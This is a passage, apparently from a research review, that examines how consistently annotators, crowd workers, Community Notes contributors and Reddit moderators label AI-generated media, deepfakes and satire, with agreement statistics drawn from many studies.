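With 134 posts, the usual approximate formula gives a 95% confidence interval for kappa of about 0.56 to 0.81, which includes Krippendorff's cut-off for tentative conclusions, 0.667. The same figures imply that when one annotator called a post a deepfake, the other agreed roughly a little over 80% of the time.

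Agreement on the final label was higher than on two of the criteria behind it. This can happen because failing one criterion is enough to reject a post. If one annotator rejects a cartoon dragon only because it could not exist, and another only because it looks nothing like a genuine recording, they disagree on two criteria but give the same label. The kappa for the first criterion was only 0.49 because nearly every synthetic post shows some person, object or place, which makes chance agreement very high.

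Agreement on the resemblance criterion fell from an alpha of 0.92 to a kappa of 0.55, but the drop probably means little. The first-round percentages for the criteria are consistent with a base of about 18 posts, too few to give a stable figure. After the annotators compared notes, agreement rose on watermarks and on whether a post was synthetic, but did not change on the deepfake label. This pattern would fit if discussion mostly helps people notice what is visible in a post, though the first round is too small to prove it.

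### Which posts caused trouble

The annotators thought that generative AI had produced 72 of the 75 deepfakes. They also counted 177 posts as generated or manipulated, a total that includes all digital graphic design because they could not tell whether someone had made an infographic with AI or by hand in PowerPoint. They recorded graphic design separately, and only 141 of the 177 posts were AI-generated or 3D-rendered. Counting all graphic design as generated makes agreement easy, but the category then includes many ordinary office graphics.

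Mixed videos were harder to label, and one short AI segment was enough for a video to count as partly generated. The annotators applied the first three criteria only to the synthetic parts, but judged false appearance by how those parts functioned in the whole video. They classified the synthetic content by its dominant character, so a realistic car driving along a rainbow failed the plausibility test even though the car could exist. Some posts had deepfake segments hidden inside long compilations. Even with these rules, Rijsbosch and colleagues found the boundary highly subjective for mixed content and videos with several segments.

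A few exceptions depended on context. Photorealistic war footage from a video game did not count as a deepfake if viewers could clearly see that it came from a game. A news program that showed an AI clip as an exhibit and a real speaker in front of a generic AI backdrop could also be exempt. In each case the annotator had to judge how obvious the context was, a kind of judgment that the rest of the codebook does not require.

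The annotators judged only the visuals because they could not assess audio consistently across languages. The TikTok video about Chancellor Merz and gasoline prices combined real pictures with an AI voice-over, so under this codebook they would probably have labeled it "no signs of generation or manipulation", even though the EU definition covers audio.

Some synthetic posts probably escaped the annotators. They marked 14 posts as unclear, and five posts that they had marked as unclear or as showing no signs of generation carried a platform's AI label. They had spent a long time on each of those five without finding clear enough evidence. Because the rule favored "no signs" in doubtful cases, two annotators could most easily make the same mistake on the most convincing fakes. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a study of TikTok and Instagram by the research group AI Forensics, had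 a similar problem. Two coders labeled the posts by hand because detection software was unreliable on blurry frames and mixed clips. They took a conservative approach to unclear content, and the study acknowledges an unavoidable margin of error.

### How often platforms labelled the same posts

Deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views. Of the 75 deepfakes, 43 came from the risk keywords, and platforms had put an AI label on 14 of those, or 33%. With so few posts, the true rate for similar content could be from about a fifth to nearly a half. The 33% also depends on the annotators' rule of answering yes when in doubt, which brought in borderline posts that a platform might reasonably have left unlabeled.

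A separate experiment did not depend on annotators' judgment. On September 21, 2026, the team used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, then uploaded them from empty accounts. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17, and YouTube, which received only the videos, 5 of 8. Fifteen of the 17 files contained machine-readable signs of AI origin when they were generated. Platforms therefore leave much synthetic media unlabelled even when its origin is certain and the file contains the evidence, so borderline calls by the annotators are unlikely to explain all of the unlabelled deepfakes.

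### What a kappa of 0.68 covers

The annotators ignored intent because the Commission treats the deepfake test as objective. They also ignored AI disclosures in the picture and caption. This made sense for a study measuring how many deepfakes carried a disclosure, but it meant disregarding one of the main differences between an honest satirist and a fraudster.

The false appearance criterion, the only one about the effect on viewers, had little independent influence. Annotators automatically answered no if any other criterion failed, and were instructed that yes was likely if the others were met. The criterion's kappa of 0.67 is almost the same as the final label's 0.68, which is consistent with it mostly repeating the earlier answers.

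Under these rules, the TikTok news report about the Pattersons is a deepfake despite the words "ai satire news" in its caption, and so is the photorealistic clip of a finance minister taxing garden gnomes. Two annotators could agree on both without considering whether the maker was joking. They had no field for satire or parody, and they did not assess whether a post was evidently creative, which decides whether the EU's lighter duty applies.

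The kappa of 0.68 therefore measures agreement on whether a post that seems synthetic is also plausible and realistic. Moderators must make a similar judgment to apply Meta's disclosure duty, so the figure is a fair guide to how consistently people could apply it. It is a poor guide for Meta's "High Risk" label and TikTok's ban on misleading content, because both depend on the content's effect.

### Distortions built to a known intent

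Annotators who find a post on social media can only infer why someone made it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through Deception*, avoided this problem by making the posts themselves. They took 2,000 news items, each with an image, a caption and a trustworthy article, and had the language model GPT-4o play creators with a stated aim and a plan for achieving it. They then changed either the caption or the image. Each change was a subtle distortion, a significant distortion or a faithful rewrite. This produced 12,000 items for which the intent was known because the researchers had specified it.

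Three graduate students checked 240 of these items, half with altered captions and half with altered images. They saw each original next to its altered version and decided whether the change could mislead readers. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among three or more judges, was 0.88 for captions and 0.70 for images. The students' majority verdict matched the intended label for 99.2% of the captions and 89.2% of the images.

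These kappas are higher than the one for EU deepfakes, but most of the items were easy. The students disagreed on 36 of the 240 items, 32 of them subtle distortions. The sample appears to be evenly divided among the classes. If so, the students disagreed on 32 of 80 subtle distortions and only 4 of the other 160 items. A single kappa for the whole sample doesn't show that they nearly always agreed on blatant cases but often disagreed on subtle ones.

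Wu and colleagues attributed 33 of the 36 disagreements to real ambiguity, one to an annotator's mistake and two to faults in the generated images. In one ambiguous case, the original caption was about a pack of gray wolves in Yellowstone National Park, and the altered caption called the pack dangerous and placed it near popular hiking trails. An annotator could decide that nothing in the original supported the claim of danger, or that a pack in Yellowstone could reasonably imply some risk to visitors because the park is full of popular trails. In another case, the altered photograph of a flooded California road included smoke and people carrying their belongings, which the students could see as ordinary illustration of a flood or as deliberate exaggeration. More care would not have settled either case, because the students had noticed the same changes and differed on how much exaggeration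 counts as misleading.

Wu and colleagues also told the students what the simulated creator wanted to achieve and asked whether the distortion fitted that aim. Kappa was 0.73 for captions and 0.64 for images. When they gave the students the creator's plan instead, kappa was 0.77 and 0.64. The students agreed somewhat less about intent than about misleading effect, even though they had been told the intent. Part of the difference may be statistical, because most items did match their aims and kappa is lower when most answers are the same.

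Enforcement is harder than this test. A moderator rarely has the undistorted original for comparison. The students also never had to decide whether a false picture was satire, because every item kept the tone of professional news and the harmless versions were faithful paraphrases and reconstructions. The results show that trained people can recognize a clear distortion of a known story but often disagree when the distortion is slight.

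### Satire and purpose in real posts

Researchers who collect real political deepfakes have to consider satire. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024) introduced the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which covers political images and videos, including simpler edits called cheapfakes. Coders record whether the person who shared an item presented it as real or fake, along with its communication goals, which include satire, entertainment, education, reputational damage and political interference. An item can have several goals, so coders can mark it as both satire and reputational damage.

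This variable is closer to "deceptive or creative" than anything in the EU codebook. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that assigning goals "involves subjectivity and inference", and their article gives no agreement figure for the variable. It matters because only a fraction of the political deepfakes that Wack, Walker and colleagues have studied are deceptive, as they point out in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (2025).

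*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same database, shows that even the simpler choice between real and fake takes a lot of work. Two people code every incident, and a third settles persistent disagreements. To build a test set for detection software, the researchers then had ten professional labellers judge each item without searching the web. Experts in political deepfakes used fact-checking sites and their knowledge of events to recheck every item on which seven or fewer labellers agreed, along with any that at least one labeller had called real. They removed the few items that remained too ambiguous, which left 232 images and 173 videos.

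The labellers' instructions counted memes and cartoons as fake, so an obvious drawing got the same label as a fabricated depiction of an arrest. The experts labelled hybrid items, such as real war footage with a false location or a genuine newscast that shows a deepfake, by the dominant communicative intent of the whole item. Lin and colleagues concede that such a newscast could fairly be called true or false. High agreement on "fake" in this dataset would therefore be weak evidence of agreement on deception.

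Studies of ordinary videos suggest that purpose is hard to code. *A Multimodal Framework for Measuring Creator Communication on Short-Form Video* (2026) analyzed TikTok videos by 16 creators who campaign against antisemitism. Two experts decided whether each video in a sample used any of six strategies, including humor, personal storytelling and calls to action. Their kappa averaged 0.42 across the six strategies, so agreement on humor alone may have been higher or lower. These creators were open about their cause. The purpose of people who want to pass off a fabrication as a joke, or a joke as news, would presumably be harder to identify.

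### What raises agreement

Annotators agree more when the answer is visible in the post. In *PoliTok-DE* (2025), a study of German TikTok posts, alpha was 0.81 for whether a post was political, 0.74 for whether it referred to the state of Saxony, and 0.48 for whether it contained intolerance. Rarity cannot explain the gap between the last two, because about a fifth of posts got a yes on each. References to a place are usually explicit, while a video can convey intolerance indirectly through the combination of picture, sound and text, and satire often works the same way.

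Splitting a vague question into finer ones does not always improve agreement. The EU criteria are finer than "is this a deepfake?", yet annotators agreed on some of them less often than on the overall label. Finer questions help most when their answers can be observed, such as whether the caption contains the word "satire" or whether the account has posted similar jokes before. They also show where annotators disagree. But someone still has to draw an overall conclusion from the answers, and two people who agree on every answer can reach different conclusions.

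Comparing posts can also help annotators agree. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025), three trained coders looked at pairs of posts and chose which fitted a description better. They judged 100 pairs for each characteristic, including whether a post was AI-generated, how believable it was, and whether its topic was satire. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. For most characteristics, including satire, a language model had already given the two posts in each pair opposite labels, so the coders were generally choosing between a likely example and a likely counterexample. Moderators judge one post at a time, and knowing that one clip is more satirical than another does not tell them whether either may stay up.

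More evidence helps annotators when it is relevant to the question. *MIC* (Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of news photographs in which an AI tool changed one detail to clash with the caption, such as a poster for the 2014 World Cup in a street scene from 1951. Two annotators decided which edited images to keep for the test set. They judged whether each image looked realistic, whether the edit matched the plan and left the rest of the picture unchanged, and whether the written explanation of the clash was correct, using outside sources to check the explanation. They agreed on 97.4% of the images, with an alpha of 0.81.

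That alpha meets Krippendorff's stricter standard, but it measures agreement on quality control. The annotators knew which detail was false and did not have to judge whether the image would deceive anyone or why someone might have made it. Zeng and colleagues also discarded every image on which the two annotators disagreed, which makes the test set cleaner for training and scoring software but leaves out the disputed cases. The published figures are consistent with roughly 40 such disagreements among 1,533 candidates, plus 92 images that both annotators rejected.

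### Why agreement after discussion is different

Many studies resolve disagreements through adjudication, in which annotators discuss the disputed items, label them again, or send them to a third person. Adjudication produces a usable final label and often catches mistakes, but it cannot show how reliable the original judgments were. Reliability concerns what people decide independently, and annotators who have discussed a case are no longer independent, since one may have persuaded the other or the more senior may have prevailed.

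The effect on kappa can be large. In the earlier example of 100 posts with few deceptive ones, the two judges disagreed on 10 posts and their kappa was 0.44. If they discuss those 10 posts and agree on 8 of them, 4 as deceptive and 4 as not, percent agreement rises from 90% to 98% and kappa rises to 0.89. If they then labelled another 100 posts separately, their kappa would probably fall back toward 0.44, unless the discussion had given them a rule they could apply to new cases.

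Published agreement figures are sometimes calculated after annotators have revised their labels. *TikStance* (2026), a dataset of political conversations on TikTok, reports alphas of 0.72 to 0.74 for people's stance toward Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Kamala Harris, all above the conventional threshold of 0.7. The annotators had relabelled inconsistent items before these were calculated, so the alphas overstate how often two people would agree unaided. In *Crafting Synthetic Realities* (2024), a study of photorealistic AI images on Instagram and Twitter, the coders discussed discrepancies until their agreement was satisfactory, which almost any pair of coders could achieve with enough discussion.

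Rijsbosch and colleagues followed a better order. They discussed the first 50 posts, labelled new ones independently, and calculated agreement before resolving their differences, so their 0.68 measures independent agreement. However, the annotators had written the codebook together over several revisions, so they probably shared an understanding of it that the text does not fully convey. New annotators with only the document would likely agree less, and platforms usually have to rely on such annotators.

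Adjudication by a third person can also hide how uncertain a label is. *AnimalFarm* (2026) studied AI-generated images that use humanlike characters, often animals, to express hatred. Two annotators labelled every image as hateful or not. They agreed on 96.0%, with an alpha of 0.56, and a third annotator decided the rest. Most disputes involved details, such as a choice of color or an animal's clothing, that left the hateful intent unclear. Among images made from text prompts, the first two annotators disagreed on 141 of 7,956, and the third labelled 74 of those hateful and 67 not. A classifier that uses the final labels is trained on those 141 images as though they were as clear as the 7,815 on which the first two annotators agreed.

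## Crowd workers, survey respondents and Community Notes contributors

The trained annotators who applied the EU's deepfake definition reached a kappa of 0.68. Platforms and researchers also rely on people with far less training, including crowd workers who do short paid tasks, survey respondents, and volunteers who write and rate notes on X posts. These people agree much less, even when asked only whether a video is real. Researchers have rarely asked them to tell deception from satire.

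### Is this video real?

Soprano and colleagues took 48 videos from each of two research collections, AV-Deepfake1M and the Trusted Media Challenge (TMC). The median length was 7 seconds for the AV-Deepfake1M clips and about 56 seconds for the TMC clips. Each set of 48 had 12 authentic videos and 36 with altered sound, an altered picture or both. Ten workers judged each video, and almost all the workers lived in the United States.

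| Measure | AV-Deepfake1M | TMC |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.113 | 0.353 |
| Average agreement between two workers | 57.5% | 67.7% |
| Judgments that missed a manipulation | 54.7% | 36.7% |
| Judgments that called an authentic video manipulated | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Manipulated videos that the majority missed | 26 of 36 | 16 of 36 |
| Authentic videos that the majority called manipulated | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
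| Videos that the majority judged correctly | 43.8% | 64.6% |

Both alphas are far below Krippendorff's cut-off for tentative conclusions. The accuracy figures are lower than they would be on a platform, because three quarters of the videos were manipulated and workers mostly erred by missing manipulations. Calling every video manipulated would have scored 75%. If only 5% of the videos were manipulated and the majority vote had the same error rates as on AV-Deepfake1M, it would be about 89% accurate but would still miss almost three quarters of the manipulated videos.

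Pooling judgments helps when workers make different mistakes. Suppose each worker has a 70% chance of spotting a particular fake, and a video counts as manipulated if at least six of ten workers say so. If the workers judge independently, the group catches the fake about 85% of the time. If each worker has only a 30% chance, the group catches it about 5% of the time. Adding workers then lowers the group's chance further, because most people take the video for real and a larger group is more likely to reflect that.

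Majority voting reduced false alarms from 22.5% of individual judgments to one authentic video in 12. However, the majority missed more of the manipulated videos than individual workers did, at 72% versus 55% on AV-Deepfake1M and 44% versus 37% on TMC. Mistakes on TMC were concentrated in videos with both sound and picture altered, where 58% of judgments were "authentic", compared with 28% for altered sound alone and 23% for an altered picture alone. Some workers may have watched with the sound off, because the instructions did not tell them to keep it on.

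Soprano and colleagues also tried Dempster-Shafer aggregation, which gave more weight to workers who had judged their other videos accurately. On AV-Deepfake1M, it caught 13 manipulated videos instead of 10, but false alarms rose from one to three. On TMC, it caught 24 instead of 20, and false alarms rose from one to two. Neither overall difference was statistically significant. A platform could weight workers this way only if it already knew the right answers for some of the videos they had judged.

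The minority's answers also matter for questions about effect, such as the EU's test of false appearance. If three in ten workers think a synthetic clip is real, that is evidence that some viewers would believe it, and a majority vote discards this evidence. The evidence is imperfect because the workers knew they were looking for manipulation and saw no caption or account. People scrolling through a feed are probably less suspicious, but they have more context. The workers did not consider why anyone had made the videos, so their judgments are not evidence of intent.

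People do little better with still images. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to tell photographs from AI-generated pictures, using 120 deliberately difficult examples. They were right 54% of the time, and some images misled people consistently, so a majority vote would usually get those images wrong.

### Agreement depends on the comparison

Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues (2026), in *SynthForensics*, showed people pairs of short videos and asked which had better quality, which was more realistic and which could be a fake. One video in each pair came from their own collection of synthetic clips of people. The other came from one of nine older synthetic collections in 100 pairs and was real footage in 10. They kept the answers of 118 participants, about 37 of whom judged each pair. Agreement between participants, measured by Krippendorff's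 alpha, was low throughout and close to zero when the other video was real.

| Question | All pairs | Other video synthetic | Other video real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which has better quality? | 0.260 | 0.242 | 0.050 |
| Which is more realistic? | 0.247 | 0.195 | 0.022 |
| Which could be a fake? | 0.152 | 0.112 | 0.066 |

People flagged the new clips as fake about equally often beside other synthetic videos (37.5% of the time) and beside real ones (40.2%). The older synthetic videos were much easier to spot and were flagged 84.1% of the time. Agreement was therefore higher when one of the two videos looked obviously worse. When the new clips were shown beside real footage, about a third of the answers on quality and realism were "equal".

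Alpha falls to about zero if every pair gets the same mixture of answers, so a value near zero doesn't mean that people answered at random. Ten pairs are also too few to estimate alpha precisely. For all three questions, alpha was higher for the full set than for either group of pairs, because mixing easy and hard comparisons raises the disagreement expected by chance. Moderators usually see a single clip with nothing to compare it to, so these alphas can't be used to predict how well they would agree.

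Leotta and colleagues did not remove people for disagreeing with the majority, because they thought a minority preference could be valid. When they dropped the quarter of participants whose answers were furthest from the consensus as a check, the overall preference for their clips changed by little more than one percentage point. So an average can be stable even when individuals disagree a lot. About half the participants had experience in AI or computer vision, so the general public might do worse at spotting fakes.

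People also suspect genuine videos. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) describes three online experiments conducted with American adults in 2023. In the third, 365 people each watched one version of an educational video about viruses, then said whether someone had digitally altered it.

| Answer | Unaltered recording | Synthetic face and voice |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 14% | 54% |
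| Don't know | 39% | 28% |
| No | 47% | 18% |

Two random viewers would have given the same answer only about 40% of the time, whichever of these versions they watched. People who thought the video was altered tended to find its message less credible, whether or not they were right. The synthetic version still averaged 5.64 out of 7 for credibility, compared with 6.18 for the recording. Both gave the same accurate lesson, so many viewers could suspect the footage and still reasonably believe the presenter. Asking people whether a clip is synthetic is therefore a poor way to learn whether it misled them. Wegmann and colleagues used only one video for each condition and tools from 2023, so the percentages would probably differ for current AI video.

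### Facebook's rules and personal opinion

Crowd workers agree somewhat more when they have rules to apply, though the difference is smaller than the kappas suggest. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had removed, most of them about the Palestinian-Israeli conflict. Ten Arab annotators judged each post without knowing that it came from Facebook. They first decided whether it broke any of the rules in a translated summary of Facebook's standards, then whether they personally thought it should be removed. Fleiss' kappa was 0.522 for the rules and 0.366 for personal opinion.

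Roughly half of this gap in kappa comes from the different rates of "yes" answers. Annotators found a violation in 40.6% of judgments and personally favored removal in 28.8%, and a more lopsided split lowers kappa for the same raw agreement. The published figures imply that two annotators gave the same answer about 77% of the time when applying the rules and 74% of the time when giving their personal opinion, a difference of only about three percentage points.

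The design may also have understated the difference. The same people answered the opinion question immediately after five questions about the rules, so the rules may have influenced their opinions. Magdy and colleagues also excluded anyone who scored below 80% on test posts with clear answers, which probably raised agreement on both questions. Putting each question to a separate group would better separate the effects of applying a given rule (prescriptive annotation) and giving one's own view (descriptive annotation).

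The annotators often agreed that Facebook had been wrong to remove a post. At least seven of the ten found no violation in 236 of the removed posts (53%) and a violation in 147. They mostly accepted the removal of hate speech, including hate speech against Jews, but not the removal of posts that supported Palestinian resistance. One removed post asked for God's mercy on Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas, and none of the ten personally thought it should come down. Facebook prohibits praise for people involved in terrorism, but people can disagree about whom that rule covers.

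The posts came from users who answered an appeal for removed content during a campaign against Facebook, so they can't show how often Facebook makes mistakes overall. Most are ordinary text posts. The summary of the rules included a ban on manipulating media to mislead, but the study gives no separate agreement figure for it. The result is still relevant to satire, because a rule against misleading media also relies on terms that people interpret differently.

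### Agreeing that a claim is false

Two people can agree that a post is false and still disagree about whether it should stay up. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) tested this in the summer of 2021 with 1,120 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Each person saw two false headlines, one favorable to each party, and was told that fact-checkers had found both to be false.

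| Answer about a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| I would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

Even after being told that the headlines were false, respondents rated about 20% of them as somewhat or very accurate, and they were more likely to believe the ones that favored their own party. Appel, Pan and Roberts therefore repeated the analysis with only the people who rated a headline as inaccurate. Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. The gap also remained for eight headlines that both parties, on average, considered similarly inaccurate.

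Some of the disagreement came from party loyalty. Democrats wanted to remove 75% of the false headlines that favored Republicans but 64% of those that favored Democrats. Republicans showed no such gap. Beliefs about accuracy, rather than favoritism, seemed to explain about 62% of the Democrats' gap.

Party explains only some of the disagreement. If all the headlines were alike, a 69% rate would mean that two randomly chosen Democrats gave the same answer about 57% of the time, and the figure for two Republicans would be about 55%. Real agreement would be somewhat higher, because some headlines are easier to agree on, but a panel from one party would still be far from unanimous.

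*Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* reports a similar result from a different survey experiment, with scenarios that included Holocaust denial and false claims about vaccines. The parties still differed when the researchers looked only at respondents with accurate beliefs about the subject. The study is not a replication of the headline experiment, which came out later and used different material.

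Both surveys measured what people want done about false claims, and neither covered AI videos or jokes. Their results suggest that people who agree that a clip is deceptive may still disagree about what a platform should do with it. This is a problem for researchers who ask people whether "this deceptive post should be removed", because a "no" could mean that the respondent thinks the post is satire, or that they think it's deceptive but want it left up.

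### How Community Notes works

Community Notes is X's system for letting users add context to posts. A volunteer contributor writes a short note and labels the post as misleading or not misleading. Other contributors then rate whether the note is helpful. The note appears publicly under the post only if contributors who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. In practice, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), a note needs about 5 ratings to receive the status "not helpful" and about 10 to receive "helpful". Until then, its status is "needs more ratings".

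The form for writing a note has two fields for satire. A contributor who considers a post misleading can mark it as satire that people might mistake for fact, and one who considers it not misleading can mark it as clearly satire. Contributors who choose different fields may agree that the maker was joking and disagree only about whether viewers will get the joke. For the TikTok report about the Pattersons, for example, one contributor might think the absurd story and the word "satire" make the joke clear, while another might point to the realistic news format. Few other data sources separate the maker's purpose from the effect on viewers as clearly.

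A researcher could use these fields to see how often contributors disagree about the same AI-made joke, by finding posts that one contributor marked as misleading satire and another as clear satire. The results would be somewhat biased, because people who think a joke is obvious have little reason to write a note unless someone else has already called it misleading. The main studies of AI-made posts in Community Notes do not make this comparison, and the way they select notes removes most of the disagreement before the analysis.

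### AI-made posts in Community Notes

Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs, in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 91,452 posts from January 2023 to January 2025. Each had a Community Note that called it misleading and that contributors had rated helpful. Based on the notes, a language model classified 4,577 of the posts, about 5%, as AI-generated.

People agreed much less about which posts were AI-generated. Three trained research assistants reviewed 400 of the posts with their notes and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.322. The published figures imply that two assistants gave the same answer about 68% of the time. They answered "yes" in 75% of judgments on posts that the model had classified as AI-generated and in 22% of judgments on the others. If those rates held for the whole collection, the assistants would have put the AI share at about 25%, compared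 with the model's 5%. Some of that difference probably comes from assistants suspecting genuine images, and some from notes that explained why a post was misleading without mentioning AI. The 5% is therefore better read as the share of posts whose notes pointed to AI.

Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that posts the model classified as AI-generated spread more widely than other misleading posts. After adjustment for account features and media type, these posts received about 11% more reposts, 34% more likes and 10% more views. They were also more often about entertainment (30% against 17%) and more often positive in tone (24% against 16%). The share whose main topic was satire was about the same in both groups. That share may understate how often AI is used for jokes, because a parody of a politician could count as politics, and a joke that nobody found misleading would not be in the data.

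The study concludes that AI-generated posts were slightly less believable and less harmful, but the evidence is weak. The language model, not people, rated both qualities. It gave its highest believability rating to 45% of the AI-generated posts and 42% of the others, but it also gave its lowest rating to a slightly larger share of the AI-generated posts. According to the abstract, AI-generated posts were more likely to come from smaller accounts, yet the accounts behind them had more followers on average, about 951,000 against 586,000. A few very large accounts could explain the higher average, but it makes the claim uncertain.

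Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, also included notes on which contributors had not reached a verdict. They matched about 152,000 notes written up to January 2026 to posts with images or videos, and used keywords and an AI model to sort the posts into AI-generated media, edited media, and genuine media with a misleading caption. They then measured how many posts had at least one note that contributors had settled as helpful or not helpful.

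| Type of media | Images with a settled note | Videos with a settled note |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 30.5% | 36.2% |
| Edited | 30.4% | 29.9% |
| Genuine, with a misleading caption | 28.4% | 29.5% |

Contributors reached a verdict somewhat more often on AI-generated videos than on other misleading videos, although the first note took longer to appear (a median of 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 for miscaptioned videos). Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that AI videos contain visible errors that are easy to point out, and that notes often cite AI tools as evidence. Both explanations concern a video's origin, and contributors may agree more easily on whether a video came from a generator than on whether it would mislead anyone.

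Notes are published less often than these percentages suggest, because the percentages include notes that contributors settled as not helpful. Fewer than 36% of the AI-generated videos with a note could have had a visible one. Chrysidis and colleagues also report that 81.4% of the notes on AI-generated videos were helpful, but this is probably a share of settled notes only. Earlier research they cite found that only about 11.5% of all proposed notes were published.

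Most posts with notes had no settled verdict. Contributors may have disagreed about the note, or too few may have rated it, so an unsettled note doesn't necessarily mean that contributors disagreed. A settled note isn't a clear verdict on deception either, because contributors rate the note, not the post. Someone may accept that a clip is AI-generated and still rate the note unhelpful because they think the clip is a joke that needs no explanation.

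The selection of notes hides disagreement about satire in particular. Chrysidis and colleagues kept only notes that called a post misleading, which excluded any note that marked the same post as clear satire. Drolsbach and Pröllochs kept only notes that contributors with different views had agreed on. These choices make sense for studying misinformation, and Chrysidis and colleagues also used such posts to build a test set for detection software. But a dataset made this way would count a parody as deceptive even if half its note writers thought it was obviously a joke.

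AI is also changing how contributors form their judgments. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which its chatbot Grok drafts a note on a flagged post and contributors rate the draft and suggest changes (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* reports that 59% of posts with a helpful note had at least one written by AI. Most of these AI notes were on posts where no person had proposed one, perhaps because contributors were satisfied with the AI note. Contributors who respond to the same draft are no longer judging independently. If the draft calls a parody misleading, a contributor who thinks the joke is obvious can rate the draft unhelpful without marking the post as clear satire.

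## Moderators and review boards deciding real cases

A moderator's label can get a post removed, unlike an annotator's or a survey respondent's. Two public records show how moderators and their reviewers differ. Some volunteer-run Reddit communities publish a log of every approval and removal, which covers millions of decisions but seldom includes the reasons for them. Meta's Oversight Board explains its decisions at length but has ruled on only a few synthetic or altered clips.

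### Disputes in Reddit's moderation logs

Volunteers moderate Reddit's communities, called subreddits, and some subreddits publish their moderation logs through a bot account. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) collected five years of logs from 24 subreddits, ending on November 30, 2022, the day of ChatGPT's release, in case moderators worked differently afterwards. They kept only approvals and removals, a total of 4,272,178 actions on about 3.7 million comments. People took 55.9% of the actions and bots took the rest.

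A case in this study is a comment together with every decision on it. Alipour and colleagues call a case disputed if at least two moderators took at least two different actions. For example, a filter might remove a comment, one moderator might restore it, and another might remove it again. A moderator who reverses their own decision does not create a dispute. The researchers treat the last action as correct because it is the decision that stood.

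The headline finding that moderators dispute one case in seven comes from dividing 578,251 by 4,272,178, which gives 13.54%. The second number counts actions, and a disputed comment has at least two. If the 578,251 are also actions, as the wording suggests, they belong to at most about 289,000 comments, or 8% of the total (one in thirteen).

Many of these disputes are between a person and a crude filter. One subreddit's bot removed a comment containing "entrenched" because its list for a banned topic included "tren". Bots that acted first in a dispute removed the comment 95% of the time, while people who acted first approved it 69% of the time.

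The study reports that bots took part in 46% of disputes, but also that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a person. These figures are inconsistent. Depending on which is right, disputes between people make up between 8% and 54% of all disputes, or between 1% and 7% of all logged actions. Only these disputes are evidence that two people judged the same comment differently.

### Why unclear intent leads to disputes

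Moderators and bots can record a reason for an action, but only about 594,000 of the comments had a reason that Alipour and colleagues could interpret. They sorted these reasons into types of rule, excluding comments that moderators had handled in bulk with a whole thread. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which users of one subreddit arrive together to disrupt another, also made up a larger share of disputed cases than of undisputed ones. Formatting rules accounted for almost 11% of undisputed cases and caused few disputes.

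Trolling is harder to identify than a formatting violation, which anyone can check by counting characters. Trolls post things they may not mean in order to provoke people, and someone else may post the same sentence sincerely. A moderator has to guess from the thread, the user's history and the habits of the subreddit, and two moderators may know different amounts about each. Brigading is similar because a single comment rarely shows whether its writer came with a group. Trolling is the closest category in these logs to the choice between deceptive and creative media, since both depend on whether someone is sincere.

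Alipour and colleagues also trained a language model to predict the final outcome from a comment's text alone. Disputes between people were harder to predict than undisputed human decisions, which supports the explanation that moderators were relying on something outside the text. Disputes in which a person overruled a bot were easier to predict, which suggests that many of those comments were plainly harmless.

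The evidence on intent is still indirect. A recorded reason is often just the first moderator's accusation, so a crude filter for slurs will add harmless comments to the hate speech category. Hate speech and harassment also lead to disputes for reasons other than intent, such as how harsh an insult must be before a moderator removes it. The subreddits had volunteered to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial. All the examples are text comments from before convincing AI video was common. The doubled share for trolling is therefore a reason to expect more disputes over satire than over, say, watermarks, but it isn't enough to estimate how many.

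Alipour and colleagues also examined 11,587 pairs of contradictory actions by two human moderators. On average, the second moderator had been in the role 51 days longer than the first, which they interpret as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But 51 days is a small difference among people who may have moderated for years, and longer-serving moderators may feel freer to overrule others.

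### What the logs leave out

There were only about 570,000 more actions than comments, so at least 85% or so of the comments received a single action. Nobody knows what a second moderator would have decided on those comments, so the 13.54% does not mean that moderators agree 86% of the time.

When a second moderator does review a decision, the log is more likely to show disagreement than agreement, because it records the action a moderator takes to challenge a colleague's removal of a comment, while a moderator who agrees has no reason to click anything. The second moderator can usually see what the first one did, so their judgments are not independent. Moderators also discuss difficult cases in private before anyone acts, and the log then shows one undisputed decision.

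These effects work in different directions, and researchers can't tell from the logs alone which is larger. To get a figure comparable to the 84.3% agreement among the trained annotators who applied the EU's deepfake definition, they would have to draw comments at random and have a second moderator decide each one without seeing the first decision.

### Paid moderators

Large platforms pay reviewers to apply a single set of rules and can check the reviewers' consistency in two ways. In double review, two people decide on the same post without seeing each other's answer, so the platform can calculate percent agreement and kappa directly. In a quality audit, a senior reviewer decides on a post a second time, and the platform scores the first reviewer against the senior reviewer's answer.

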